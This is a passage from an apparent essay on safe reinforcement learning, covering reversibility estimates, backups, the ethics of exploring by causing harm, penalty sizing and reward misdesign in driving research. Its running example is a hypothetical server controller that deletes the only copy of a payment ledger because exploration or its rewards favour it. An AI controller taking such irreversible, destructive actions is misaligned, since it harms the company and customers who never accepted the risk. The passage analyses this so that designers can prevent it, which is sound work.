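The constant β sets the size of the penalty, which does not apply to steps that lower h. In the ledger example, the controller would receive the penalty in the same hour as the deletion, which would avoid the credit-assignment problem.

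In the main test, an agent walked around a 7-by-7 grid and broke any vase it stepped on. After training on 4,096 random runs, h stayed level as the agent moved around but rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. An agent trained with the penalty broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often. Part of that drop may have been unavoidable, because some layouts may have had no clear path to the goal.

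The method would be harder to use on a server. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, h partly followed the clock, so every step looked slightly irreversible, though most broken vases still stood out. A server's state is full of clocks, counters and growing logs. Rahaman and colleagues also warn that if the records showed a skilled repairer fixing vases, broken vases would seem to come before intact ones. Similarly, if administrators in the records regularly restored deleted directories, deletion would look reversible even for a controller that runs with no administrator on duty.

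Random actions avoid this distortion, but a random agent has to delete things before its records can show that deletion is irreversible. It therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated copy where the damage doesn't matter. A change that never occurs in the records may get an η of zero, but that isn't evidence that the change is safe. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether anyone needs what was deleted, so it is about as large for deleting an expired cache as for deleting a ledger.

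Grinsztajn and colleagues simplified the task by training a network to take two observations from the same run, in random order, and estimate the probability that one came before the other. If the estimate is near 0.5, the change probably happens in both directions, and if it is near 1, the change is probably irreversible. An action's score is the estimated probability that the state before the action comes after the state it leads to. They proved that, if the estimates are exact, this score is at least half the probability that the policy that produced the runs returns to the earlier state, so a very low score means that this policy rarely returns.

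Concluding that no policy could get back is much harder. If the recorded policy gives every action a probability of at least ρ (rho), only a score below ρᵏ/2 rules out a return in k steps. For the epsilon-greedy controller in the ledger example, ρ is 0.01, so if restoring the directory took three particular commands in a row, only a score below one in two million would rule it out. A deletion that an operator could undo in three commands may therefore look irreversible in the records.

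Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates either as a penalty or to reject actions that seemed too hard to reverse. In one test, an agent had to cross a garden without spoiling the grass. With rejection, it learned more slowly but spoiled no grass during training. However, the estimator had already trained on the runs of a random agent, which had no reason to avoid the grass. If the rejection threshold is too low, some irreversible actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent may not be able to learn its task.

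Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate reversibility by counting how often the agent gets back to its earlier state within a set number of steps. They penalise actions with low estimates and let the agent return to its previous state when a step turns out much worse than expected. In a game about walking along a cliff, the full method cut falls from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. Almost all of this reduction came from the rollback. With the penalty alone, falls rose slightly to 2.4, which they attribute partly to frequent resets. A fall in this game sends the agent back to the start, and it can then walk back to its earlier position, so the count can treat a fall as reversible.

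In a second game, a simulated taxi made 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode without the method and almost none with it. But the method also used about 111 rollbacks per episode, which suggests that the taxi kept attempting illegal moves and the rollbacks kept cancelling them. A simulator can always restore an earlier state, but a real server can do so only if somebody has kept a copy of it.

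For language-model agents, *POLAR* (2026) searches a description of the available tools for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed call, and scores the result between 0 and 1. Because it does not count past returns, it can find a three-command restore that nobody has ever used, provided that the description is accurate.

### Backups that may not bring the data back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A company may wrongly believe that it meets these conditions because it has a backup of the ledger.

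The ledger and its backup may be on the same volume, which is a unit of storage that the system treats as one disk. Deleting the ledger's directory is then reversible, but the backup gives no protection against deleting the volume, which removes both copies.

The backup may also be out of date. If the company makes one at midnight and the controller deletes the ledger at six in the evening, a restore returns the ledger to its midnight state and loses eighteen hours of payments. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Data Integrity* list transaction logs, which record every change since the last backup, among the ways to protect data. Without such a log, the loss may be merely costly if the bank's records show the missing payments, and much worse if no records do.

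If the company discovers the deletion late, restoring the backup can destroy data too. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file and someone else edit it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in every trial. A method that removed only the agent's change kept the other edit if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged. In the ledger example, rolling back the whole server after thirty days would erase thirty days of other work. If the company kept backups for only fourteen days, the last copy of the ledger would be gone before the service failed, and the deletion would have become irreversible without any further action by the controller.

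A backup that nobody has ever restored is like the command that either always works or never does. If the company thinks the backup is equally likely to work or fail, no policy that depends on it is safe at a level of 0.98. A successful test restore does not change the backup, but it can raise the company's confidence enough to meet that level. The lecture slides put this more bluntly, saying that backups are useless and that people care about restores.

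Backups don't cover unsaved work. Programmers save their work by committing it to a version history, which they can copy to another machine. Deleting the project folder just after making that copy is reversible, but deleting it an hour later destroys the work done since. Waghmare and Sufi found that closing a browser tab with unsaved text was also reversible only in some cases. Reopening the tab restored text from plain text boxes in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from an editor with formatting.

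Finally, a restore can succeed but come too late. Suppose it takes 240 hours, and the company can survive only 72 hours without its payment service. Then φ₂₄₀ is 1 and φ₇₂ is 0, so the deletion is reversible but catastrophic. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also require a return within a fixed time, which would rule out this deletion. Even a shorter delay can do damage. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its reliability book, warns that if Gmail showed an empty mailbox for too long, users might wrongly believe that their mail was lost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is prohibitive. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to act, but it does not distinguish a ledger that is gone from one that can be restored, but too slowly.

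In each of these cases, whether the action can be reversed depends on the recovery arrangements around it, so it is hard to give a tool a permanent label. When Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of an AI, only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's own draft list, partly because of different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery.

Engineers can make some irreversible actions reversible. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, each tool saves everything it would need to reverse its action before it acts. For the command that deletes a whole database, the tool saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, because nothing can reconstruct them after the command has run. No such preparation can recall an email or a payment, so *CoAgent* delays them until no other agent's work can force it to undo them.

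Recovery arrangements can also stop working. If a nightly backup job stops, a deletion that the controller has learned to treat as reversible becomes irreversible, and the controller may have no measurement that shows the change.

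## The argument against learning by destroying, and the objections to it

A controller that deletes the only copy of the payment ledger may learn something from it thirty days later, but by then the company has lost its payment service. The case against letting a controller learn in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No later gain can make up for the loss.
2. The knowledge is available in another way.
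3. The people who would bear the loss have not agreed to the experiment.
4. Therefore, the controller should not learn by causing the loss.

The conclusion depends on the moral principle that nobody should impose an irreparable loss on people who have not agreed to it just to learn something that could be learned without the loss. This duty falls on the people who build and run the controller, since the program only follows its learning rule.

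Medical ethics has a similar principle. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947), rules for experiments on people written after the Nazi experiments of the Second World War, makes the subject's voluntary consent essential and allows an experiment only if no other method would give the results. Losing a ledger is rarely as bad as losing a life, so applying the same rules to a company that manages its own servers needs further argument.

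### Bounded rewards

Most proofs that a learning method works show that its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best choices, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. These proofs usually assume that rewards are bounded, meaning that they always lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. If rewards in a bandit problem lie between 0 and 2, a bad trial loses at most 2. Ten bad trials lose at most 20, or 0.002 per round over 10,000 rounds. A method can therefore try every action at the start and still have a good guarantee, because the early losses are small when averaged over many rounds.

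In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe that nearly all theory about sequences of decisions assumes in some form that every error is recoverable. When actions also change the state of the system, the proofs usually need regular resets or a way back from every state, in addition to bounded rewards. In the ledger example, hourly rewards lie between 0 and 2, but there are no resets and no way back after the failure. The company then loses a reward of 1 every hour, so the average loss never shrinks.

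An error can thus be irreparable either because the loss from a single step has no limit or because the error leads to a trap state. Liaw and Plaut study the first case with a simple model. A controller already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. In each round it receives an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation, and either commits (follows the policy) or abstains (does nothing). Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. A controller that abstains doesn't find out what it would have earned by committing.

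In the model, an input x's unfamiliarity is its distance from the origin, ‖x‖. At the origin, the reward for committing is positive. The model also assumes that similar inputs bring similar rewards. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the rewards for committing differ by at most Kd, where K is a constant. The possible damage therefore grows steadily with unfamiliarity.

### Why a careless first trial can cost too much

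The first theorem concerns inputs whose average distance from the origin is infinite, which can happen even though every input is a finite distance away. Suppose half of all inputs lie further out than 2, a quarter further than 4, an eighth further than 8, and so on. Each doubling of the distance adds at least half a unit to the average, and the distance can double without limit, so the average is infinite.

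For any such distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that there is a reward function under which every method that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. In their proof, committing earns 1 − K‖x‖ and abstaining earns 0, so the regret from committing in the first round is at least K‖x‖ − 1. The average of this lower bound is K times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Regret in later rounds is never negative, so those rounds cannot reduce the total.

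With small changes, the proof also applies to a method that commits with some fixed probability, or one that first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. It therefore covers an epsilon-greedy controller, which sometimes picks actions at random no matter how strange the input is.

No company can lose an infinite amount, so the theorem does not literally describe a lost ledger. It still matters in practice because the average loss from a careless trial may depend almost entirely on rare, extreme inputs. A designer who has seen only ordinary inputs has no good way to estimate that average.

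### Why caution is sometimes not enough

The second theorem describes a case where no method does well. Suppose the controller runs for T rounds and every input lies exactly distance T from the origin. Two reward functions are consistent with all the information the controller has. Committing always earns 1 under the first function and loses KT − 1 each time under the second. The controller can find out which function is correct only by committing.

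If the controller ever commits and the harmful function is true, it loses at least KT − 1. If it never commits and the harmless function is true, it misses a total reward of T. When the two functions are equally likely, the average regret is at least about half of one of these amounts, which is about 5,000 in either case with K equal to 1 and 10,000 rounds. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever the controller does.

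Liaw and Plaut conclude that the controller should then always abstain. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a controller that always abstains also has regret proportional to T. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement, which most ledger owners would share, that causing a loss is worse than missing a gain of about the same size.

When some inputs are familiar, a cautious method can do better. Liaw and Plaut propose one that always abstains outside a ball around the origin with radius ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds (about 9.2 for 10,000 rounds). It divides the ball into small cubes and averages the rewards in each. It keeps committing in a cube until the average is so low that committing there would not be worthwhile, even allowing for noise and variation within the cube. After that, it always abstains there.

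The method therefore still learns from its own mistakes, but it makes them only where a mistake costs at most about K × ln T. If all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T. Leaving out constants and powers of ln T, the bound is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The first term is the loss from learning inside the ball, and the second is the loss from abstaining outside it. The exponent in the first term is 2/3 if one number describes each input and 0.99 if 98 numbers do, so the guarantee is of little use for a server with hundreds of measurements.

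Other assumptions also fit deletion badly. The designer must know K and the amount of noise, and doing nothing must always be safe, which it isn't when a disk is filling up. The assumption that similar inputs bring similar rewards is the hardest to accept, because a directory of old output and the directory with the ledger may look almost identical.

Liaw and Plaut add that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given number of rounds. A loss of 10,000 cancels everything a controller could earn in 10,000 rounds, but averages only 0.0001 per round over 100 million. They suggest trap states as an alternative model, and the ledger example has one. In practice, a loss is irreparable if the company can't recover from it in the time it has. Losing the only ledger meets that condition but most other deletions don't, so the argument doesn't support a general ban on deleting.

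### Heaven or Hell

The *Heaven or Hell* problem shows why a controller that can fall into a trap needs some outside knowledge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes the example from a 2005 work by Hutter. In one environment, action α leads to hell (a reward of 0 in every round) and action β to heaven (a reward of 1 in every round). In a second environment, the two are swapped. The controller cannot tell beforehand which action leads to heaven, and it cannot reverse its choice.

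No learner can do better than guess, and half the time it loses 1 per round for as long as it runs. Bounding the rewards does not help, because they are already between 0 and 1. More intelligence does not help either, because the learner has no evidence to reason from until it has made an irreversible choice.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) groups solutions to the problem by their assumptions. Most research assumes the learner can recover from every error. A smaller body of work gives the learner enough knowledge in advance to avoid disasters. An even smaller one, which includes the paper's own method, lets the learner ask a mentor for help. A controller cannot recover from deleting the only ledger, so the knowledge it needs to avoid doing so has to come from the designer or from somebody it can ask.

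The problem is harsher than most real cases because it offers no third option. The controller in the ledger example can put off deleting anything for a long time while it carries on with its nine routine actions, and in that time somebody may find out what the directory contains.

### When a trial is worth the risk

Owners take risks with their systems every day, so the mere possibility of disaster can't be enough to forbid a trial. They can compare the average gain from a trial with the average loss. Let p be the chance of disaster, L the loss if it happens, and G the total gain if the action turns out to be harmless. Trying pays, on average, only if

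(1 − p)G > pL

With p = 0.001 and G = 100, the average gain is 99.9, so trying is worthwhile as long as L is below 99,900. An owner who would lose a million should refuse, because the average loss would be 1,000, about ten times the average gain.

Now suppose that the controller's rewards cap L at 100, as they do in the ledger example, where rewards never fall below 0 and a service that runs forever returns 100. The controller then calculates an average loss of 0.1 and goes ahead. It would do so at any p below one half, whereas an owner with a million at stake would refuse unless p was below about one in 10,000. Between those two values of p, the controller will try what its owner would forbid, even if it knows p exactly and reasons without error.

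If nobody has tried an action, p is unknown, and trials are a poor way to measure it. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.001, the owner would need 2,995 trials in a row without a disaster, and if p were 0.001, that many trials would very probably include at least one. The owner therefore has to estimate p from other knowledge, such as what the directory contains and which programs use it.

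One way to remove the cap is to change which rewards the controller's model allows. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an idealised learner whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but whose model of the world also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, its model predicts that familiar actions will keep earning them. An unfamiliar action offers little extra gain and, under that model, might bring −L, so the learner avoids it without anyone having to impose the loss.

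The learner leaves exploration to one or more trusted mentors. A mentor takes over whenever the learner's estimate of its own future falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that, when the learner acts for itself, it does not cause a new kind of event before a mentor has caused it, provided that a short enough rule can identify the event. An administrator who clears out old output has already caused the event "somebody deletes a directory", so protecting the ledger requires a narrower description, and the guarantee gets weaker as the description gets longer. The learner also considers more possible worlds than any computer could, so practical versions would only approximate it.

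### Whether the knowledge is available elsewhere

Besides simulators, designers of learning controllers already use records of past operation. *Improvement of Systems Management Policies Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller trained on records made while a conventional policy, based on queueing theory, ran the system. This avoided the poor performance that can occur while a controller learns on a live system. But records cover only what happened, so if nobody ever deleted the ledger, they contain no example of the failure that follows.

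Often the simplest alternative is to wait. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the economic term "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions about land development.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original work assumes information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the information arrives only when somebody develops the land, nobody learns anything by waiting. Whether information arrives without action is also the central question in the dispute about whether a controller has to try things for itself.

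In the ledger example, waiting would show that the directory is still needed, without anything being deleted. The service next reads the ledger at hour 720, so a record of which files each program opens would include that read after thirty days. Waiting only postpones a one-time reward of 1. However, a program that reads a directory once a year would probably not appear in a thirty-day record, so a month without reads is weak evidence that the directory is useless.

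Having another way to learn also changes when a trial is worthwhile. Suppose that inspecting the directory shows for certain whether deleting it is safe, but reduces the value of the outcome by 1. With p = 0.001 and G = 100 as before, inspecting first and deleting only if it is safe is worth 99.9 − 1, or 98.9. Deleting at once is worth 99.9 − 0.001L. Inspecting first is therefore better whenever L exceeds 1,000, far below the 99,900 at which a blind trial stops being worthwhile, so a company can have good reason to inspect even when it could lose much less than its whole business.

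### Whether anyone agreed

A company can agree to risk its own data, but it can't agree on behalf of the customers whose payments are recorded in the ledger and who may have to prove that they have paid.

Consent also requires knowledge, and nobody agreed to risk the ledger, because nobody knew it was in the directory. Van de Poel (2015) writes in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that people can't give informed consent to the risks of a new technology if nobody has identified them. He adds that it may be impossible to find everyone a technology will affect, and that requiring consent from each of them would give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else.

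Van de Poel proposes replacing individual consent with sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment with new technology. Several apply directly to a learning controller. There must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and somebody must monitor the experiment and be able to stop it. The experimenters must contain the risks as far as they reasonably can and scale up slowly. The people affected must know about the experiment, have some influence on it and be able to withdraw. Any harm should be reversible, and if that is impossible, the victims should receive compensation.

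Another condition is approval by a democratically legitimate body, which seems excessive for a controller that runs inside one company. Approval by the people responsible for the data would be a sensible substitute, after someone has told them which directories the controller can delete.

If everyone who could lose something knowingly agrees, as when a researcher runs a controller on their own machine, the moral argument no longer applies, because the trial wrongs nobody. The trial may still be foolish, because the loss is irreparable and the knowledge is available elsewhere.

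### Breaking systems on purpose

Engineers at respected companies already cause failures in live systems on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. They first choose a measurement, such as the error rate, that shows whether the system is working normally. They predict that it will stay normal, then crash a server, break a disk or cut a network connection for part of the system, and compare that part with another they have left alone. The practice's manifesto, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, strongly recommends experimenting on real traffic, because systems behave differently under real use.

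If this is acceptable, why shouldn't a controller learn from failures too? Part of the answer is that the manifesto requires engineers to minimise the "blast radius", the share of users and systems that an experiment can harm. Netflix engineers quoted by the IEEE Computer Society write that an application not designed for such experiments needs new tools, including guard rails that limit the damage. A chapter on LinkedIn in *Chaos Engineering* (Rosenthal and Jones, 2020) also requires a simple recovery plan that can return everything to normal.

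Even with these limits, experiments go wrong. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter in another book on the practice, notes that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps. The chapter also admits that some of its authors' experiments, meant for a small percentage of users, spread to more of them through cascading failures. They had to stop these experiments in an emergency, which prevented a much larger crisis.

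An emergency stop would not have saved the ledger, because the harm would have been complete before anyone saw a reason to stop the experiment. Under the manifesto, measurements over a short period count as a sign that a system is working normally, but the payment service works normally for thirty days after the deletion. An engineer who deleted the ledger in a chaos experiment and then checked the error rate for an hour would conclude that the system had tolerated the deletion well.

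Chaos engineering is therefore a good precedent for deleting something that has a tested copy. An engineer can destroy one of three copies of a database to check that the other two take over, if the engineer has good reason to expect them to. A controller that picks actions at random makes no such prediction and doesn't check whether other copies exist.

### Harms that only a trial can reveal

A stronger objection is that, although better prediction helps, some harms are impossible to foresee. Amodei and colleagues say some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators can't perfectly reproduce many complex situations. Van de Poel makes a similar point about technology in general, citing David Collingridge's control dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time they are clear.

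This objection is correct, and the claim that the knowledge is always available in another way is false. But that doesn't justify unlimited trial and error. The lack of another source of knowledge is only one of van de Poel's conditions, and experimenters also have to contain the harm and be able to stop. He recommends introducing a technology gradually, so that people can learn from small errors before they risk large ones.

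A modified trial can often give the same information without the irreparable loss. If the records don't show whether any program needs a directory, an administrator can block access to it for a month and keep the contents. If the payment service fails, the administrator restores access, and the company has lost some hours of service. The administrator still learns by causing harm, but the company can recover from it. This approach doesn't work for actions such as publishing medical records, where the harm is complete as soon as anyone reads them.

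### The cost of never exploring

Refusing to explore also does harm. The lost gains are harder to see than a deleted ledger, but a company may go without them every day for years.

Recent theory has put lower limits on errors of this kind in a simpler setting. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), a learner classifies a series of T inputs, some of which an adversary has corrupted. It may decline to answer, which counts as an error only if the input was genuine. The learner doesn't know how genuine inputs are distributed. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces every learner to make either on the order of T^α wrong answers or on the order of T^(1−α) needless refusals. With α = 1/2 and a million inputs, that is about a thousand wrong answers or a thousand needless refusals, ignoring constants. If the number of wrong answers hardly grows with T, the number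 of needless refusals has to grow almost in proportion to T.

A learner that refuses to answer may also miss the chance to learn the right answer. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives a method for this case that stores every input, even those whose answer it never learns. Its guarantee matches that of a learner that always receives the answer, up to a constant factor and a small number of extra refusals. Lack of feedback therefore does not explain the drawbacks of caution in this setting. However, the setting treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, so a few are acceptable. An owner has reason to accept far more needless refusals when one mistake could end the business.

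How much caution is justified depends on what is at stake. An expired cache holds nothing of value, so refusing to delete it out of caution only wastes disk space. An unidentified directory may hold data the company needs to survive, which justifies using a little disk space to keep it for another month.

### The conclusion that survives

The original conclusion was too broad because it seemed to rule out trials whose harm the owner could repair and risks that everyone involved had accepted. A narrower version, which withstands the objections, is that nobody should let a controller try an action to learn from it if the trial might cause an irreparable loss, unless three conditions hold: no other reasonable method would give the knowledge, the expected gain outweighs the loss as its victims would judge it, and those people, or someone entitled to decide for them, have knowingly accepted the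 risk.

This version allows a controller to restart servers, clear caches and delete files that have tested backups. It also allows the month-long test of a blocked directory. It forbids epsilon-greedy exploration on a live system when the list of actions includes deleting a directory that nobody has identified, because a random choice ignores all the conditions. The controller can't check the conditions from its rewards either, since a reward is a single number that doesn't show whether a customer agreed to the risk or whether an administrator could have answered the question by opening the directory.

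## How large a penalty must be, and what the reward range can and cannot do

A designer who foresees the loss of the ledger can add a penalty for deleting it. This can ensure that the best policy under the rewards avoids the deletion. However, rewards alone can't ensure that the controller avoids it while still learning, because a controller that explores at random may delete the ledger however large the penalty is.

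### The threshold for the ledger

With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to delete the ledger, because the immediate gain is 1 and the discounted future loss is only about 0.07.

Suppose the designer adds a single penalty P when the service fails. The deletion stops being worthwhile when

0.99⁷²⁰ × (100 + P) > 1

which requires a P of more than about 1,290. This is 645 times the highest reward the controller can ever receive. Most of that size only offsets the discounting. A penalty in the same hour as the deletion would need to be just over 0.93, but to set one, the designer would have to know that this particular directory held something important. A penalty for a failed service requires no such knowledge.

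Instead of adding a penalty, the designer could raise the discount factor. Above about 0.993, the best policy is to keep the ledger. At 0.9999, the future rewards lost by deleting it are worth about 9,300 at the time of the deletion, which gives the controller a very strong reason to keep it. The rewards still run from 0 to 2, so the designer can protect the ledger with a narrow reward range, provided that the controller gives enough weight to the distant future.

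However, a high discount factor slows learning. Suppose the estimate for routine work starts at 0 and the controller updates it once an hour, setting it equal to the new target each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate comes within 1 per cent of its correct value after 458 hours, or 19 days. With 0.9999, it takes more than five years.

### Penalties for delayed failures

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a general formula for systems without chance events. The designer lists the states that count as failures, and the learner receives a penalty C in every step after reaching one. If every dangerous action leads to failure within H steps, the best policy avoids all such actions as long as

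C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. The formula compares the worst safe course, which earns r_min forever, with the most rewarding dangerous one, which earns r_max until the failure.

It gives a penalty of about 1,387 an hour for the ledger, where rewards are between 1 and 2 while the service runs. A penalty of 13 an hour would be enough, because the deletion earns the top reward only once, not 720 times. But a designer who doesn't know how the failure happens can't rely on the lower figure.

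The factor 1/γᴴ grows quickly with the delay, doubling about every 69 hours at γ = 0.99. If the service read the ledger only once a year, the single penalty would have to be about 10³⁸, close to the largest number the common 32-bit floating-point format can hold.

Thomas, Luo and Ma avoid this difficulty by assuming that failure comes soon after the mistake, as when a driver is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. Their program learns a model of the system and uses it to predict ten steps ahead, where 1/γᴴ is only about 1.1. On four simulated walking and running robots, it matched or beat several other safe learning methods with far fewer safety violations. Larger penalties reduced violations but slowed learning. The program still began by acting at random, since it needed data for its model. Predicting 720 steps ahead would be much harder, because each prediction builds on the errors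 of the one before.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in systems without chance events, under mild conditions, some finite penalty makes the best policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. Every larger penalty works too. Designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, but the researchers warn that choosing an enormous one to be sure can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their theorem applies to the controller that has finished learning and does not guarantee safety during learning.

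### When only some deletions do harm

Suppose a server has fifty directories that look alike to the controller. Deleting any of them earns 1, and one of them holds data the company needs. If the penalty for losing that data arrives at once, the controller compares a gain of 1 with an average loss of P/50. In general, if a fraction q of deletions does harm and each deletion gains g, the penalty deters deletion only if

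P > g/q

The best policy deletes all fifty directories if the penalty is below 50 and none if it is above 50. No penalty makes the controller delete the 49 that are harmless to delete and keep the one that is needed. A penalty gives the controller a reason to use whatever information it has about the directories, but does not add to that information.

Delay and rarity each raise the required penalty, and their effects multiply. If the harm takes 720 hours to appear and also ends the service, as with the ledger, the penalty has to exceed about 69,300. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their method to chance events, which has the same problem. Its guarantee holds only if the chance of harm from a dangerous action, discounted for the delay, exceeds the chance of harm on the safe course. For the fifty directories, the safe course could have at most about a one in 69,000 chance of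 ever ending in failure, and few real servers are that reliable.

Rearranging the formula shows how much risk a given penalty allows. A controller with an immediate penalty of 100 and a gain of 1 will carry out any deletion whose chance of harm is below 1 per cent. If it makes fifty independent deletions with a risk just under that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 per cent. A designer who picks 100 because it looks large may not have meant to allow that much risk.

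### Crash penalties in self-driving research

Researchers on self-driving cars have made this mistake repeatedly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return, so the best policy under those rewards would choose a certain collision over staying parked.

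They then tested the rewards with a gamble. The car can stay parked, or it can set out with a probability p of arriving safely and a probability 1 − p of crashing halfway. The rewards are indifferent between the two when

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Suppose staying parked is worth 0, arriving is worth 10 and crashing is worth −90. Then p is 0.9, and the rewards approve of driving as long as the car crashes on no more than one trip in ten. On trips of 10 kilometres, that is about one crash every 95 kilometres.

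Even under the most cautious of the nine sets of rewards, a car would have counted as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes are harmless, but that does not explain the leniency of the other eight.

The likely reason is how researchers choose the numbers. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the learner drove acceptably. A mild crash penalty can help at that stage, because a learner that crashes often may learn to stay still if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. In either case, the final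 penalty should reflect how bad a crash is, and Knox and colleagues discuss measuring this in money.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving rewards still penalised collisions without accounting for the risk the car had taken. Some designs made the penalty depend on the speed at impact, which measures severity but ignores reckless driving that doesn't end in a crash. The review also found no safety standard that defines safe driving in a form designers could use for rewards.

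The same test would work for deletion. A designer can decide the largest risk of losing a ledger that is worth taking to free a given amount of disk space, and compare it with the largest risk the controller would take under its rewards. If the space is worth one dollar and the ledger ten million dollars, the controller should accept a risk of at most one in ten million, and an immediate penalty for losing the ledger has to be ten million times the reward for freeing the space.

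### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, whatever the other rewards are. They call this the Minmax penalty and calculate it from two properties of the task, not from how bad an outcome is. They study undiscounted tasks that always end, in which the designer has marked some end states as unsafe.

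The diameter D is the largest average number of steps that any policy can take to reach an end state, from any starting point. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For two policies, take the starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and note the difference. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The comparison has to leave out pairs that are equally safe, since they would make C zero in almost any real task. If R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards, the reward for an unsafe end state should be just below

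min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

An unsafe shortcut can earn the learner at most R_max − R_min in extra reward per step, for at most about D steps, so the penalty must exceed that total. Dividing it by C accounts for chance. If the safer policy reduces the risk by only a tenth, the penalty must be ten times as large to make the reduction worthwhile.

The chain-walk is a small example with four states. From the start, one action leads directly to an unsafe end state, and the other leads to a middle state one step from the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the safe route totals −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy goes there. It takes the safe route when the unsafe state's reward is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2, C = 1, R_min = −1 and R_max = 0.

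The result changes when actions can misfire. Suppose the first action has the opposite effect a quarter of the time, and a quarter of attempts to leave the middle state fail and take another step. The safe route now has an average total penalty of 2.33. A reward of −2.2 for the unsafe state was low enough before, but now the best policy heads for the unsafe state to escape the penalty for waiting in the middle.

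In this case the formula gives −4, although any reward below −2.33 is enough. The 2023 paper stated that its formula was exact, so that any milder penalty would make the best policy unsafe. The chain-walk with misfires is a counterexample. A later version dropped the claim. On a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds for the Minmax penalty and state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard.

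The learner therefore approximates the required penalty. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. The most recent paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), keeps this rule and points out that the rule adds no settings for the designer to tune.

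They first tested the method on a grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a patch of lava, where a quarter of the learner's moves went in a random direction. They tried fixed rewards for the lava from 0 down to −5, trained for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Mild lava penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and severe ones slowed learning. The automatic penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made more of the moves random.

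In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in Safety Gym, a set of tasks for safe learning. Any collision ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 1,000 steps. Over ten runs, the automatic penalty led to far fewer collisions than an ordinary learner or two methods that aim to keep collisions below a set limit, even when that limit was zero. The robot earned less reward, partly because the rewards favoured heading straight for the goal.

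These learners found out about lava and obstacles by running into them. The rule also works poorly with long delays. In the ledger example, estimates range from 0 to about 100, so the automatic penalty would be about 100, far below the 1,290 needed at a discount factor of 0.99. This does not contradict the theory, which assumes no discounting, but most practical controllers discount.

### Where the range lies

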